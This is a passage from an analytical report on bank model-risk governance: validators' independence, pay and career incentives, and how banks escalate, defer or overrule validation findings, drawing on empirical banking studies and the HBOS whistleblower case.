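The study's main weakness is that it depends on so few banks. If one of the seven banks had lost 80 per cent of its share value instead of 10 per cent, the average return of the group would have been 10 percentage points lower. The other 72 banks had neither reporting line, and some of them may have had no CRO at all. Boards that wanted to hear directly from a CRO may also have been more cautious in other ways, so they might have done better whatever the reporting line. The study recorded the reporting lines before the crisis, which rules out bad results causing banks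 to change them. However, Aebi and colleagues acknowledged that they could not statistically rule out hidden differences between the banks, such as how cautious their boards were.

The period was also favourable to a powerful CRO. Aebi and colleagues noted that a CRO who restrained lending during a boom could have lowered a bank's returns and even its share price. Their results therefore can't show that reporting to the board benefits a bank over a whole economic cycle. Share returns also don't show how good the banks' models were, because many other things affected those returns.

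Aebi and colleagues also describe a study by Ellul and Yerramilli, who measured risk more directly at 74 large US bank holding companies. They built an index of the strength of risk management, partly from measures of the CRO's power. Banks with a high score in 2006 held fewer mortgage securities without government backing and had a smaller share of bad loans during the crisis. This suggests that the standing of risk managers affects what a bank does. But the index combines several features of a bank, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the reporting line.

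### The dispute over structure and rigour

In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and OCC wrote that the quality of validation depends on the rigour and effectiveness of the review "rather than on organizational structure". Their earlier guidance (OCC, 2011) named separate reporting lines as one way to support independence. It also treated reporting lines, title and rank as signs that the validators' boss had enough influence to get problems fixed.

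The new sentence, which refers to the structure of the bank's "risk management function", can be read narrowly or broadly. On the narrow reading, the agencies don't mind whether validators report to the head of enterprise risk or the head of operational risk, as long as their reviews are good. On the broad reading, they also don't mind whether validators work for the developers' boss. The narrow reading fits the rest of the guidance better, because the agencies still make independence and standing part of effective challenge. However, a bank that follows the broad reading takes little risk, since the guidance is not enforceable.

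A review can be careful even if the reviewer works alongside the developer. But supervisors and boards usually have to decide where validators sit and whom they report to before they know how good the reviews will be, and that decision can affect how candid the reviewers are.

Supporters of structural separation can also point out that structure is easier to check than rigour. An examiner can see from an organisation chart in a few minutes whether the head of modelling manages the validators, but has to understand the model to judge whether a review was rigorous. Pressure on a validator inside the team that builds the models may also leave no trace in the files, because a validator who knows that the head of modelling will decide next year's assignments can feel that pressure without being threatened.

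Critics of separation argue that it leaves validators knowing less about the model. Developers make hundreds of small decisions about data and method, and a validator who sees only the finished model may not learn which of them were doubtful. A colleague can question a choice, such as excluding refinanced loans, on the day a developer suggests it, while a separate validator may raise it months later, when correcting it would delay a launch. Developers may also become defensive with outsiders and answer only the questions they are asked.

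The surveys offer some support for this concern. Only 40 per cent of the respondents in Deloitte's survey had dedicated model risk staff with the expertise to validate financial crime models, such as those that detect fraud. RMA reported gaps in knowledge and skills even in teams with enough people. At banks with more than $250 billion in assets, validation teams had an average of 115 staff and were 18 short of the number they wanted. These figures show that validators often lack knowledge, but they don't show that separation caused the problem, because the same people might lack that knowledge even if they sat with the developers.

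ProSight's results suggest that many banks have put validators in the right department without giving them much power. Although 89 per cent of institutions had model risk staff in an independent control group, only 54 per cent of respondents said that their institution understood the importance of independence very well or extremely well. Only 40 per cent said that, after a sufficiently severe review, their institution would stop using a model until it had fixed the problem.

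The two sides would need to measure what share of flaws validators notice, what share of those they report, and what share of the reported flaws the bank repairs. In an invented example, validators inside a building team notice 90 per cent of a model's flaws and report half of those, and the bank repairs 60 per cent of what they report. The bank then corrects 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 27 per cent, of the flaws. If separate validators notice only 70 per cent but report 80 per cent of those, and the bank's repair rate is the same, it corrects about 34 per cent. On these assumptions, separation corrects more flaws as long as separate validators notice more than about 56 per cent of them.

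The answer changes if developers accept criticism more readily from a close colleague. If they fix 90 per cent of the flaws an inside validator reports, the bank corrects about 40 per cent of its flaws, which is more than it would with separate validators. None of the three surveys measured any of these rates, so neither side can show that its arrangement corrects more flaws. A large bank could get some evidence by planting the same errors in similar models and giving the models to validators in different arrangements.

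For now, a separate validation unit seems the better choice for a bank's most important models, because lost knowledge is easier to restore than lost candour. A bank can give separate validators access to the developers' code, raw data and abandoned versions, and invite them to design meetings. It is much harder to write a rule that stops validators worrying about the manager who controls their next job. A bank with only a few modellers can probably manage no more than separate staff in one unit, with regular checks by internal audit.

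## Validators' pay, status and careers

A separate reporting line stops the head of modelling from controlling a validator's next job, but a validator can still lose money, goodwill or a promotion by objecting to a model. Suppose the validator in the lending example works for the CRO, discovers that the developers left out the refinanced loans, and expects the finding to delay the launch by three months.

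If a bank pays bonuses from a pool that grows with its profit, a validator who delays a model loses money, though probably not much. If the validator expects a £20,000 bonus and the delay lowers the bank's annual profit by 1 per cent, a proportional cut is £200. A manager who marks the validator down as uncooperative and cuts the bonus by a quarter takes away £5,000, 25 times as much. The lost profit matters more at a small bank, where one model can account for much of the profit, and for people who own many of their employer's shares, as safety reviewers at AI companies may.

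Managers outside the validation team can also affect a validator's career. The head of small-business lending, for example, may comment on the validator's annual appraisal or help decide on transfers. Deloitte's survey found that almost all small banks had no more than about ten full-time validation staff, which leaves few senior posts. Validators may therefore want to join one of the teams they review, often the obvious next job because their skills fit model development best.

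Banks have good reasons to let staff move between model development and validation. People who have built models know where the awkward decisions are, and the best modellers would probably avoid validation if it offered no way to advance. Rather than ban these moves, a bank could make validators wait a year before joining a team whose models they have reviewed, and keep that team's manager out of their appraisals.

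### When it pays to report a flaw

Suppose the validator weighs the cost of a quarrel now against the risk of being blamed later for having kept quiet. A validator who thinks only of these costs reports the flaw if:

chance of blame × cost of blame > cost of a quarrel

In this invented example, reporting a flaw leads to a quarrel that does the validator 10 units of harm, and being blamed for staying silent does 100. If the chance of blame is 0.05, silence has an expected harm of 5, so the validator keeps quiet. If the chance is 0.15, the expected harm is 15, so the validator reports the flaw. The validator's choice changes when the chance of blame passes 0.10.

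In this comparison, the size of the bank's loss affects the validator's choice only if a bigger loss makes blame more likely or more severe. Otherwise, the validator would make the same choice whether the flaw cost the bank £1 million or £1 billion.

A validator who keeps quiet about a flaw gets blamed only if the flaw causes a visible loss and someone traces that loss back to the review. If these have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, the chance of blame is 0.15. If the bank keeps poor records and the second probability falls to 0.1, the chance of blame is 0.05, which is too low to make the validator speak up. Recording who reviewed each model therefore gives validators a reason to report flaws, as well as giving examiners a record to consult.

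The threat of blame is weaker when the blame would come later. If the validator discounts future penalties at 10 per cent a year, an expected penalty of 15 counts as about 11 today if the blame would come in three years, and about 9 if it would come in five. In the second case the validator keeps quiet. Validators therefore have especially little reason to report flaws that show up only in a recession, and they may have changed employers by then.

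Career worries add to what a validator expects to lose from the quarrel. Suppose there is a one in five chance that the head of small-business lending will decide on the validator's next post, and that the validator values the post at 50. This adds 10 to the expected loss from the quarrel, raising it to 20, so even a validator who faces a 0.15 chance of blame keeps quiet.

The validator can also record the flaw but call it minor. Suppose this causes friction of only 2 and cuts the chance of blame from 0.15 to 0.05, because the validator can later point to the log. The validator's expected loss is then 2 + 5 = 7, compared with 10 for a frank report and 15 for silence. A bank that checks only whether validators recorded a flaw will miss the understated rating, so somebody outside the validation team should review a sample of severity ratings.

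Validators threatened with more blame may report every trivial flaw. The bank can reward good findings instead. If the chance of blame is 0.05 and the reward is worth 6, the validator gains 5 from avoiding blame and 6 from the reward, and the total of 11 outweighs the harm of the quarrel. The bank has to judge the quality of the findings, though, because rewarding every finding would lead validators to fill the log with minor points. The calculation also leaves out conscience and professional pride, which probably lead many validators to report flaws even when it is not in their interest.

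### What the pay rules require and leave open

In 2009 the Financial Stability Board, a body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the largest economies, issued principles on pay at financial firms. Under these principles, risk control staff should be independent and have appropriate authority. Their pay should reflect the importance of their role and should not depend on the business areas they oversee.

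The EU's Capital Requirements Directive has similar requirements. Banks must pay control staff for meeting the objectives of their own function, whatever the results of the business areas they control. A board-level remuneration committee must directly oversee the pay of senior risk and compliance officers. Under European Banking Authority guidelines, most of a control employee's pay should be fixed.

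The UK kept very similar rules on control staff after it left the EU. It abolished its general cap on bankers' bonuses in 2023, while the EU still limits a bonus to the amount of fixed pay, or twice that amount if shareholders agree.

Under these rules, a bank could not pay a validator a bonus for the on-time launch of the small-business lending model, but it could link part of the bonus to the whole bank's profit. The EU's detailed requirements apply to staff whose work materially affects the bank's risk. That group includes the managers of control functions but may not include junior validators. EU banks must also defer part of these people's bonuses for several years and may reduce the deferred part if things go wrong, so these staff have more to lose if they are blamed later. Staff with small bonuses are exempt from deferral, so it probably affects the head of validation more than the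 person who tested the model.

The rules barely cover promotions and transfers, although a better job may be worth far more to a validator than one year's bonus. They also don't set a ratio between control staff's pay and developers' pay. Nobody appears to have published a sound comparison of validators' and developers' pay, which would have to match people by experience, seniority and location.

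### The rank and pay of chief risk officers

Research on pay and rank in risk management has concentrated on executives. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) covers 72 listed US bank holding companies, which together held 78 per cent of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007.

For each year from 1994 to 2009, Ellul and Yerramilli recorded:

- whether the bank had a CRO or an equivalent officer
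- whether the CRO was an executive officer
- whether the CRO was among the five highest-paid executives
- the CRO's pay, without shares and options, as a proportion of the chief executive's total pay
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in banking or finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average bank's

They combined these measures into an index using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination that best captures how the measures vary together. They compared the index with each bank's tail risk in the following year, meaning its average share price fall on the worst 5 per cent of trading days. This fall averaged 4.7 per cent across the sample.

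Ellul and Yerramilli found that a bank whose index was one standard deviation higher had about 5 per cent less tail risk, after allowing for differences in size, profitability, capital, funding and lending. This is equivalent to an average fall on a bad day of about 4.4 per cent instead of 4.7 per cent. When they also allowed for lasting differences between banks, so that the estimate came from changes within each bank over time, tail risk was about 13 per cent lower, equivalent to an average fall of about 4.1 per cent. Banks with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 also had higher profits during 2007 and 2008, as well as the smaller share of bad loans that Aebi and colleagues mentioned. The link between a higher index and smaller holdings of mortgage securities disappeared when Ellul and Yerramilli allowed for the especially large holdings of the biggest banks.

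The evidence for pay on its own is weaker. When Ellul and Yerramilli replaced the index with the CRO's relative pay and a measure of board oversight, relative pay was linked to tail risk in comparisons across banks. Neither measure was significantly linked to tail risk after controlling for lasting differences between banks. In the crisis years, the CRO's relative pay was associated mainly with higher profits, while board oversight accounted for most of the association with lower tail risk and fewer bad loans.

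Pay may still matter more than these results suggest, because Ellul and Yerramilli could seldom observe CROs' pay, and their rough estimates could easily hide a real effect. American listed companies must disclose the pay of only their five highest-paid executives, and the CRO was one of them in only about a fifth of the annual observations. For the other CROs, they assumed pay just below that of the fifth-highest-paid executive. Where a bank had no CRO, they used the chief financial officer's pay if it was available.

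It is also hard to tell cause from effect, since a cautious bank may both take fewer risks and give its CRO a higher rank. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this explanation. Banks with high tail risk during the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk functions afterwards and did not strengthen them more than other banks, as one would expect if lasting attitudes to risk shape both. Ellul and Yerramilli then estimated each bank's index from the improvement at other banks of similar size between 1998 and 2000, which the bank's own attitudes should not affect, and the association with lower tail risk remained. They concluded that changes in banks' appetite for risk could not explain all of the association, but accepted that the effects of risk appetite and of the risk function are very difficult to separate.

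The US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 allowed a stronger test of a narrower question, whether risk oversight functions affect bank risk. The act required listed bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets to have a chief risk officer, and those with at least $10 billion to have a risk committee on the board. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) followed 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. It compared banks that had to change to comply with banks that already complied, and separately compared banks just above and just below the size thresholds.

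Neither requirement reduced risk, and the first comparison found weak evidence that appointing a CRO increased it. Balasubramanyan and colleagues suggested that some banks might treat the posts as a nuisance or appoint people unqualified to catch serious problems. Their results are compatible with those of Ellul and Yerramilli, who measured how important the CRO was as well as whether the bank had one. A bank that adds a validation team to satisfy its supervisor may similarly get little from it if the team has low rank and poor prospects.

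### Risk managers' pay and the quality of loans

In *Financial regulation and securitization*, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2009) examined whether mortgage lenders checked their borrowers carefully. A lender that sells a mortgage to investors soon after making it loses little if the borrower defaults, so it has less reason to check the borrower.

Many investors treated a credit score of 620 as a cutoff, which made loans just above it easier to sell than loans just below it. Borrowers who score 619 and 621 are nearly identical on paper. If those who score 621 default more often, lenders probably checked them less carefully because they expected to sell the loans.

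Keys and colleagues report that stronger risk management departments partly reduced this problem. According to Ellul and Yerramilli, the study measured the risk manager's power by their share of the total pay of the five highest-paid executives, and lenders where this share was larger had lower mortgage default rates. Elsewhere, Ellul and Yerramilli say that a similar measure in the study captured the power of the chief financial officer, so it is not certain whose pay the study used. Lenders that wanted to be careful may have paid their risk managers more, so the higher pay need not have caused the lower default rates.

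Researchers also disagree about how to interpret the cutoff. Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, argue that lenders adopted such cutoffs because of guidelines from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages. On this account, lenders used the score to decide how carefully to check each applicant, so a jump in defaults above 620 does not show that the prospect of a sale made them careless. Lenders with better-paid risk managers might still make better loans, but the study would then be weaker evidence on whether those managers can resist commercial pressure.

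Results for these executives apply only partly to validators. A CRO can argue with the chief executive about how much risk the bank takes, while a validator several levels lower can usually only report on a model. The studies compare risk managers' pay with that of other executives. This comparison reflects rank but does not separate pay for candour from pay for profit. A CRO's relative pay could be high because of a bonus that rises with lending.

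The CRO's standing probably matters to validators indirectly, because they often depend on the CRO to argue for disputed findings. Whether a validator's own bonus affects candour needs a direct test. A large bank could randomly choose some of its validation teams to receive fixed pay instead of profit-linked bonuses, plant known errors in the models that all the teams review, and compare how many errors each group noticed but left out of its reports.

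### Standing with boards

Model risk managers who spoke to Risk.net for its 2026 column *The loneliness of the model risk manager* doubted that their boards really cared about model risk. Several said they would not dare to ask openly at their banks whether they did. According to the column, bank leaders may note a warning but rarely act on it urgently unless a regulator steps in. At some firms, managers respond to an inconvenient model result by pressing the model risk team until the result looks better, when they should be questioning the business.

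One executive at a large US bank thought it inevitable that banks put revenue first. That seems fair as a general rule, since a bank that stopped for every validation finding would lend very little, but it is a poor excuse for ignoring a serious flaw in a model that sets capital or approves credit. Waiting for regulators to act has also been riskier since April 2026, when American supervisors withdrew the guidance that validators used to cite. The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large US banks, had called for its removal, which alarmed model risk managers at those banks.

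A former head of model risk at a large US bank told Risk.net that banks that do not believe in independent challenge often choose a chief risk officer (CRO) from the business, "someone who 'understands us'". But a CRO who has run a trading desk may know better than a career risk manager where its models fail, and traders may take that CRO more seriously. A CRO who expects to return to the business has the same conflict of interest as a validator who hopes to join the developers.

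Practitioners often named Barclays and JP Morgan as banks that took model risk teams more seriously. CS Venkatakrishnan, the chief executive of Barclays, was previously its chief risk officer and had worked in risk at JP Morgan. Risk staff who see someone from their own department become chief executive have less reason to fear that arguing with the business will end their careers.

The column relies on unnamed sources, and dissatisfied people may be more willing to talk to a journalist. It gives no figure for how many banks behave in these ways. But its account fits ProSight's finding that only 40 per cent of respondents expected their institution to stop using a model after a sufficiently severe review.

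Some model risk executives hope to win more attention from boards by offering faster validation, automated tests and simpler procedures. This may work, and automation could free validators for harder questions. But boards could also come to value validators for their speed, and a validator who delays a launch for a good reason would then look like a poor performer. Risk.net's *From gatekeeper to coach* reports that model risk teams also face cuts in resources, which adds to the pressure to finish quickly.

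### Paul Moore and HBOS

From 2002 to 2005, Paul Moore was head of regulatory risk, not a model validator, at the large British bank HBOS. He oversaw executives' compliance with the rules of the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK's financial regulator, and reported to the chief financial officer, according to *Crosby resigns from FSA following HBOS allegations*.

Paul Moore said that he had warned HBOS's leaders about the bank's excessive risk-taking and that the chief executive, Sir James Crosby, dismissed him in 2005. He sued for unfair dismissal. The bank settled for more than half a million pounds, and he signed a non-disclosure agreement, according to Wikiwand's *Paul Moore (banking manager)*, a copy of the Wikipedia article. In October 2008 the government had to put billions of pounds into HBOS, and Lloyds TSB then took it over.

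In February 2009 Moore spoke publicly and sent evidence to the House of Commons Treasury Committee. The Independent reported that he described Crosby as the "original architect" of the bank's expansion. Crosby, by then deputy chairman of the FSA, resigned from that post.

Crosby later told a parliamentary commission on banking that the bank had not removed Moore for challenging it, according to The Herald. HBOS had commissioned the accountancy firm KPMG to report on Moore's departure, and Crosby called that report "completely independent". Lord Stevenson, the bank's former chairman, defended it in similar terms.

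Moore objected that KPMG was also the bank's auditor. "What were they doing [also] looking at my whistle-blowing allegations?" he asked the Sunday Herald. The commission's chairman, Andrew Tyrie, praised him as "a valuable whistleblower".

The collapse of HBOS suggests that Moore was right to worry about its growth, but it does not prove why he lost his job. A bank can dismiss someone for poor management or bad relations with colleagues even if that person's warnings are correct. The settlement does not prove the reason either, because employers sometimes pay to avoid a trial. But KPMG's report was weaker evidence for the bank than Crosby suggested, because KPMG earned audit fees from HBOS and so had a reason not to upset its directors.

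Moore's former colleagues probably could not tell which account was true. They knew a senior critic had left, but the non-disclosure agreement kept his side of the story from the public for more than three years. They would sensibly assume that a quarrel with the chief executive would harm them. In the decision model, if the harm from a quarrel rises from 10 to 20 for everyone who watched, an employee with a 0.15 chance of later blame stops reporting flaws, even if the bank had a fair reason to dismiss the critic. A bank with a fair reason can make its account more credible to staff by hiring a firm that does no other work for it to investigate, and by publishing the conclusions.

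## How findings are escalated, deferred and overruled

When a validator reports a serious flaw, the bank has to stop using the model, repair it while using it, or leave it as it is. Several people usually each make part of that decision over several months, so a flawed model can stay in use for a year without anyone openly overruling the validator.

### The path of one finding

In the small-business lending example, restoring the missing refinanced loans raises the model's estimated default rate from 2 to 3 per cent. The bank, dates and limits are invented.

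On 1 March the validator records the finding, and the head of validation rates it high. The bank plans to launch the model on 1 April, but a repair would take about three months. The model owner agrees in writing that the loans belong in the data, but proposes to launch on time, add half a percentage point to every estimate and repair the model afterwards. The head of validation sets a repair deadline of 30 June.

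The bank's policy bars any new model with an open high-rated finding, so the owner needs an exception. The head of model risk management, who runs the policy, grants one until the deadline, on condition that the bank uses the model only for loans below £50,000. By June the developers have moved to another project. The owner gets an extension to 30 September, then asks for another to 31 December. The head of validation objects, and the dispute goes to a model risk committee of risk and business executives, which grants the extension.

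In December the owner argues that the repair is no longer worth its cost. The head of small-business lending signs a risk acceptance, a document in which an executive takes responsibility for a known flaw that the bank does not intend to repair. The CRO countersigns it, and in January the board receives a report with one line about it.

| Step | Who can stop the model | Who can let it run |
|---|---|---|
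| Severity rating | Head of validation, by rating the finding high | Head of validation, by lowering the rating |
| Owner's reply | Model owner, by withdrawing the model | Nobody yet, because the policy bars the launch |
| Deadline | Head of validation, by demanding repair before launch | Head of validation can support a later repair, but the owner still needs an exception |
| Exception | Head of model risk management, by refusing it | Head of model risk management, for a limited time and use |
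| Extension | Head of model risk management, by refusing it | Head of model risk management |
| Committee decision | A majority of the committee | A majority of the committee |
| Risk acceptance | CRO, by refusing to countersign | Head of small-business lending and CRO together |
| Board report | The board, by ordering a change | The board, by doing nothing |

The exception on 1 April matters most because it puts the model into use. Before then, delay puts pressure on the owner, since the model can't be used until somebody acts. Once customers are getting loans through it, delay suits the owner because the model stays in use by default. The validator has the same evidence in December as in March, but by December has to persuade the bank to interrupt lending that is already under way.

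American supervisors used to describe parts of this process. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC wrote that control staff could grant only temporary exceptions, subject to checks such as a timeline for finishing the validation and limits on the model's use. They also expected the board to direct changes if model risk exceeded its tolerance. In its examiners' booklet, the OCC suggested that bank policies set standards for resolving problems promptly and deciding when to remove a model from use. Policies could also describe when to take a problem to the board and, if necessary, to the OCC.

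The booklet also suggested that, at small banks where one manager oversees both modelling and validation, a management committee should settle disputes by a vote in which that manager abstains. By the same reasoning, the head of small-business lending would not vote on the extension in the example. SR 26-2 contains almost none of this detail, and the OCC has withdrawn the booklet, so American banks now decide for themselves how to escalate disputed findings.

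### Overruling without saying no

An open refusal to act on a finding is the easiest override to spot, because an executive has to sign it. In 2026 the Federal Reserve and OCC dropped their instruction that banks bar or tightly constrain models with significant deficiencies. An American bank can now accept the risk of using such a model without departing from the guidance, as long as the result is not an unsafe or unsound practice.

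A deadline can be extended repeatedly even when nobody disputes the finding. In the example, two extensions kept the model in use for six months past its original deadline, although everyone agreed that it needed repair. Each request comes with a plausible reason, such as a developer leaving or data arriving late. The person who decides weighs three more months of a known flaw against the trouble of stopping the model, and three months seems short. Nobody has to decide whether six months is acceptable. A bank can force that decision by sending any second extension to a committee and making the owner state the total delay.

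A bank can also use a model before validators have finished with it, which leaves no finding to overrule. SR 26-2 accepts this for reasons such as "an urgent business need". The bank should then pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the people affected about them, and choose controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring. The Federal Reserve and OCC did not define urgency, and they no longer mention a timeline for completing the validation. A sudden market change or a supplier withdrawing an old model seems a fair reason to go ahead, but a launch date the bank chose itself usually doesn't.

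A manual adjustment made instead of a repair, often called an overlay, is harder to judge. It is quick and anyone can see its size, but in the example even a full percentage point would correct only the average. Suppose 80 per cent of customers have a true default rate of 2 per cent and the other 20 per cent, who resemble the missing refinanced customers, have a rate of 7 per cent, which gives an average of 3 per cent. If the bank sets everyone's price using the average, it charges the safer customers too much and the riskier ones far too little. If half of the safer customers then borrow elsewhere, the average default rate of those who remain rises to about 3.7 per cent, and the adjustment is too small again.

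In 2011, the Federal Reserve and OCC warned that conservative adjustments may not stay conservative. The 2026 text has no such warning, and it lists overlays, along with adjustment and redevelopment, as possible responses to a model that no longer performs as expected.

The last form is pressure on the validator to soften a finding before it reaches the log. If only high-rated findings block a launch, the owner has a strong reason to argue for a medium rating, and a validator who expects a quarrel to do them harm has a reason to agree. In a parallel case from lending, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (*Review of Finance*) reports that loan officers widely manipulated the information that went into their bank's credit ratings, and that those with low sales did so more towards the end of the year. The loan officers' incentives cut the bank's return on equity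 by 1.5 percentage points. A finding's rating depends more on judgement than a borrower's income does, so it is probably easier to shift.

This pressure is easier to detect if the bank keeps the rating that the validator gave before the owner saw the finding.

### How often it happens

No supervisor, trade body or researcher appears to publish the share of serious findings that banks overrule. Banks' examination reports are confidential. Supervisors publish many enforcement orders, but these concern banks with problems serious enough to prompt action, so they can't show how common overrides are at other banks.

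The closest evidence is a 2026 survey by ProSight, in which 82 per cent of respondents said that a periodic review of a model can lead to a new finding, and 68 per cent said that reviews sometimes trigger a new validation. Forty per cent expected their institution to pause a model after a severe enough result, but it is unclear from ProSight's article whether this means 40 per cent of all respondents or of the 68 per cent. If it is the latter, only about 27 per cent of all respondents expect a pause. Some of the others may work at banks that restrict a model's use or adjust its output instead.

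These answers describe what people expect their bank to do. ProSight also asked about past actions, and 96 per cent of respondents said that their institution had not ended any relationship with a model vendor over model risk deficiencies in the past three years. Banks may have few alternatives to a vendor, so they might be more willing to stop using their own models than a vendor's.

Some banks may also find it hard to stop a model quickly. American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (2026) covers a survey of 230 American bankers by Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software. Asked where their bank was least prepared for AI risk, 34 per cent chose procedures for shutting a model down and 38 per cent chose reporting failures to regulators. The headline's 72% is the sum of these figures, which overstates the finding because a bank can be least prepared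 in an area and still have some procedure for it. The survey is weak evidence on overrides, and it covers only AI models.

Even if banks published an override rate, it might have nothing to do with their validators. The OCC used "override" for cases in which someone ignores, alters or reverses a model's output, as when a loan officer approves an applicant whom the model rejected.

Suppose a bank's validators raise 30 serious findings in a year. The model owners fix 12 on time and get extensions for 9. The bank formally accepts the risk of 6, and the validators withdraw 3 after a dispute.

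| What the bank counts as an override | Findings | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted risks | 6 of 30 | 20% |
| Accepted risks and extensions | 15 of 30 | 50% |
| Accepted risks, extensions and withdrawals after a dispute | 18 of 30 | 60% |

All three rates are defensible. An extension may be a sensible response to a repair that proved difficult, and a validator who withdraws a mistaken finding has not been overruled. But a bank that wants to look good will report 20 per cent, and it can lower that figure further by granting extensions instead of accepting the risk.

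It is fairer to count how long findings go unrepaired after their deadlines. Suppose each of the 30 findings had a three-month deadline, and the bank looks back a year after the validators raised them. If the owners repaired the 9 extended findings six months late on average, the bank used models with known, overdue flaws for 54 months in total. The 6 accepted findings went unrepaired for the remaining nine months, which also makes 54. In this example, the 20 per cent figure leaves out the extended findings, which account for half of the overdue use.

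None of these measures includes findings that validators softened. If validators had rated another 10 serious findings as medium under pressure, the true number of serious findings would be 40, and the bank would have overruled at least 16 of them, or 40 per cent. The most useful disclosure would give all four counts, the time past each deadline, and the number of ratings that changed after the owner first saw them.

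### What the power to refuse did for mortgage lending

Lending decisions provide evidence on the value of a reviewer's power to refuse. Berg (2015), in *Playing the Devil's Advocate*, studied about 75,000 mortgage applications that a large European bank received between February 2008 and September 2011. Loan officers could approve the safer applications themselves, but the riskier ones needed approval from a risk manager, who had the final say.

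The loan officers earned more when they lent more, while the risk managers received a fixed salary and took the blame if too many borrowers defaulted. The risk managers all worked in one city, never spoke to borrowers and based their decisions on the documents the loan officers sent. They approved about 80 per cent of the applications they saw.

Comparing all the reviewed loans with all the others would be misleading, because the reviewed loans were riskier to begin with. But the bank changed its rules in May 2009. Until then, risk managers had to approve mortgages only if they were for more than the value of the property. Afterwards, borrowers with weaker credit ratings also needed approval to borrow 90 to 100 per cent of the value, and the weakest eligible borrowers needed it at somewhat lower percentages.

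Berg's 2014 conference slides give the default rates within two years of the loan's start. Among people who borrowed 90 to 100 per cent of the property's value:

| Credit rating | Before May 2009 | From May 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (no approval needed in either period) | 9.36% | 4.36% |
| 6 (approval needed from May 2009) | 14.15% | 2.54% |

A higher number means a worse rating. As the economy improved, defaults fell to 47 per cent of their earlier level in the group without review and to 18 per cent in the newly reviewed group. Relative to the group without review, defaults in the newly reviewed group fell by about 60 per cent (0.18 / 0.47 = 0.39). After the change, borrowers with the worse rating defaulted less often than those with the better one.

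In the 2014 working paper, Berg tested this more carefully on all the loans that the bank granted. In the comparison over time, review reduced the odds of default by about 60 per cent. In a comparison of borrowers just either side of the line after May 2009, it reduced the odds by 66 per cent, or about 2.8 percentage points from a starting default rate of 4.36 per cent. Trends in the affected and unaffected groups had been similar before the change, and the bank told Berg that it did not use the line for pricing or anything else.

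Loan officers could spoil the second comparison by altering an applicant's details until the application no longer needed approval. Berg corrected the estimate using the details they first entered. The corrected effect was 2.9 percentage points, down from 3.3, and remained statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level.

A bank can always cut defaults by lending less, so Berg estimated how the refused loans would have performed to judge whether the bank gained. If review halves a default rate of 5 per cent by refusing a fifth of applications, the refused loans would have had a default rate of about 15 per cent over two years, or 7.5 per cent a year. But the share of applications that ended in a loan was about a third lower under review. If review removed that third, the default rate of the removed loans would have been only 10 per cent, or 5 per cent a year. The bank expected to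 lose about 30 per cent of the loan when a borrower in this group defaulted, so the yearly loss would be about 2.3 per cent in the first case and 1.5 per cent in the second. Both exceed the bank's margin of roughly 1 per cent, so the refusals probably made money, though less in the second case.

Berg attributes the result to incentives, since the risk managers had the same information as the loan officers. Review helped experienced loan officers about as much as inexperienced ones, which counts against the idea that the risk managers knew more. This test is fairly weak because it measured experience by the number of applications a loan officer had handled and did not measure the risk managers' own skill.

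The slides also compare risk managers to the Catholic Church's devil's advocate, who argued against candidates for sainthood. The Church rarely turned candidates down, and Berg suggests that the official's presence was enough to make others behave properly. If loan officers stopped sending in their worst applications, the risk managers' 20 per cent refusal rate understates their influence, and the refused loans were not as bad as the calculation suggests. For validators, this is another reason not to treat a low rejection rate as proof of weak challenge.

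The study covers one bank, one type of loan and the years around a financial crisis. Its most important limit for model validation is that loan officers could not overrule the risk managers. It shows that a binding refusal by someone with different incentives can improve decisions, but it does not show what happens when an executive can overrule the refusal. Refusing one mortgage also costs a bank very little, whereas stopping a lending model can halt thousands of loans.

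### When overriding a validator is reasonable

That difference in cost is the best argument for letting executives overrule validators. Suppose the bank can make an extra £50 million of loans by launching the small-business lending model on 1 April instead of waiting three months for the repair. It expects a profit of £750,000 on those loans before allowing for the flaw. If the flaw adds one percentage point of defaults and the bank loses half of each loan that defaults, the flaw costs £250,000. The bank is still £500,000 better off, so an exception makes sense.

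The balance changes once the repair is possible. Over a full year the bank might make £200 million of loans with the model, and the same flaw would cost £1 million. Leaving the model unrepaired would save only the cost of the developers' time, perhaps £100,000. The override was sensible in April but is a bad decision by December, even though nobody has made a new mistake about the facts.

Validators can also be wrong about whether a flaw exists or how much it matters, especially if they fear blame for missing something. Stopping a model can increase risk too. If a bank's old lending model underestimates defaults by two percentage points and the new model underestimates them by one, barring the new model keeps the less accurate one in use. Sometimes no other model exists, as when a bank needs a daily estimate to manage its cash and the alternative is someone's guess.

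It is therefore better to put conditions on overrides than to ban them. The most useful condition is an expiry date, after which the model stops automatically unless an executive approves the exception again using current figures. This restores the pressure on the owner that the first exception removed. The executive who signs should be senior enough to refuse and should not earn a bonus from the launch, which would rule out the head of small-business lending as the only signatory. If the exception limits the model to loans below £50,000, the lending system should enforce that limit, because a busy loan officer may forget it.

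The committee should also read the validator's own account of the flaw, because an owner who summarises the dispute will tend to describe the flaw as small and the repair as expensive. Several accepted flaws can bias results in the same direction, so the board needs to see their combined effect as well as the individual cases. Five models that each understate losses slightly may leave the bank short of capital, even if every acceptance looked reasonable on its own.

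Finally, a bank can review its overruled findings to see whether the validators or the committee were right. If 8 of 10 overruled findings later lead to losses close to what the validators predicted, the committee is too ready to approve. If only 1 does, the validators are probably rating findings too severely. Ten cases are too few for a firm conclusion, so the bank should also read the individual cases.

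American banks may have to impose these conditions on themselves. Most banks in Risk.net's *Model Risk Benchmarking* expect supervisors to scrutinise model risk less in the United States and more in Europe. Executives who no longer expect examiners to ask about expired exceptions have one less reason to enforce the expiry dates.

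## Validation bought from consultancies and audit firms

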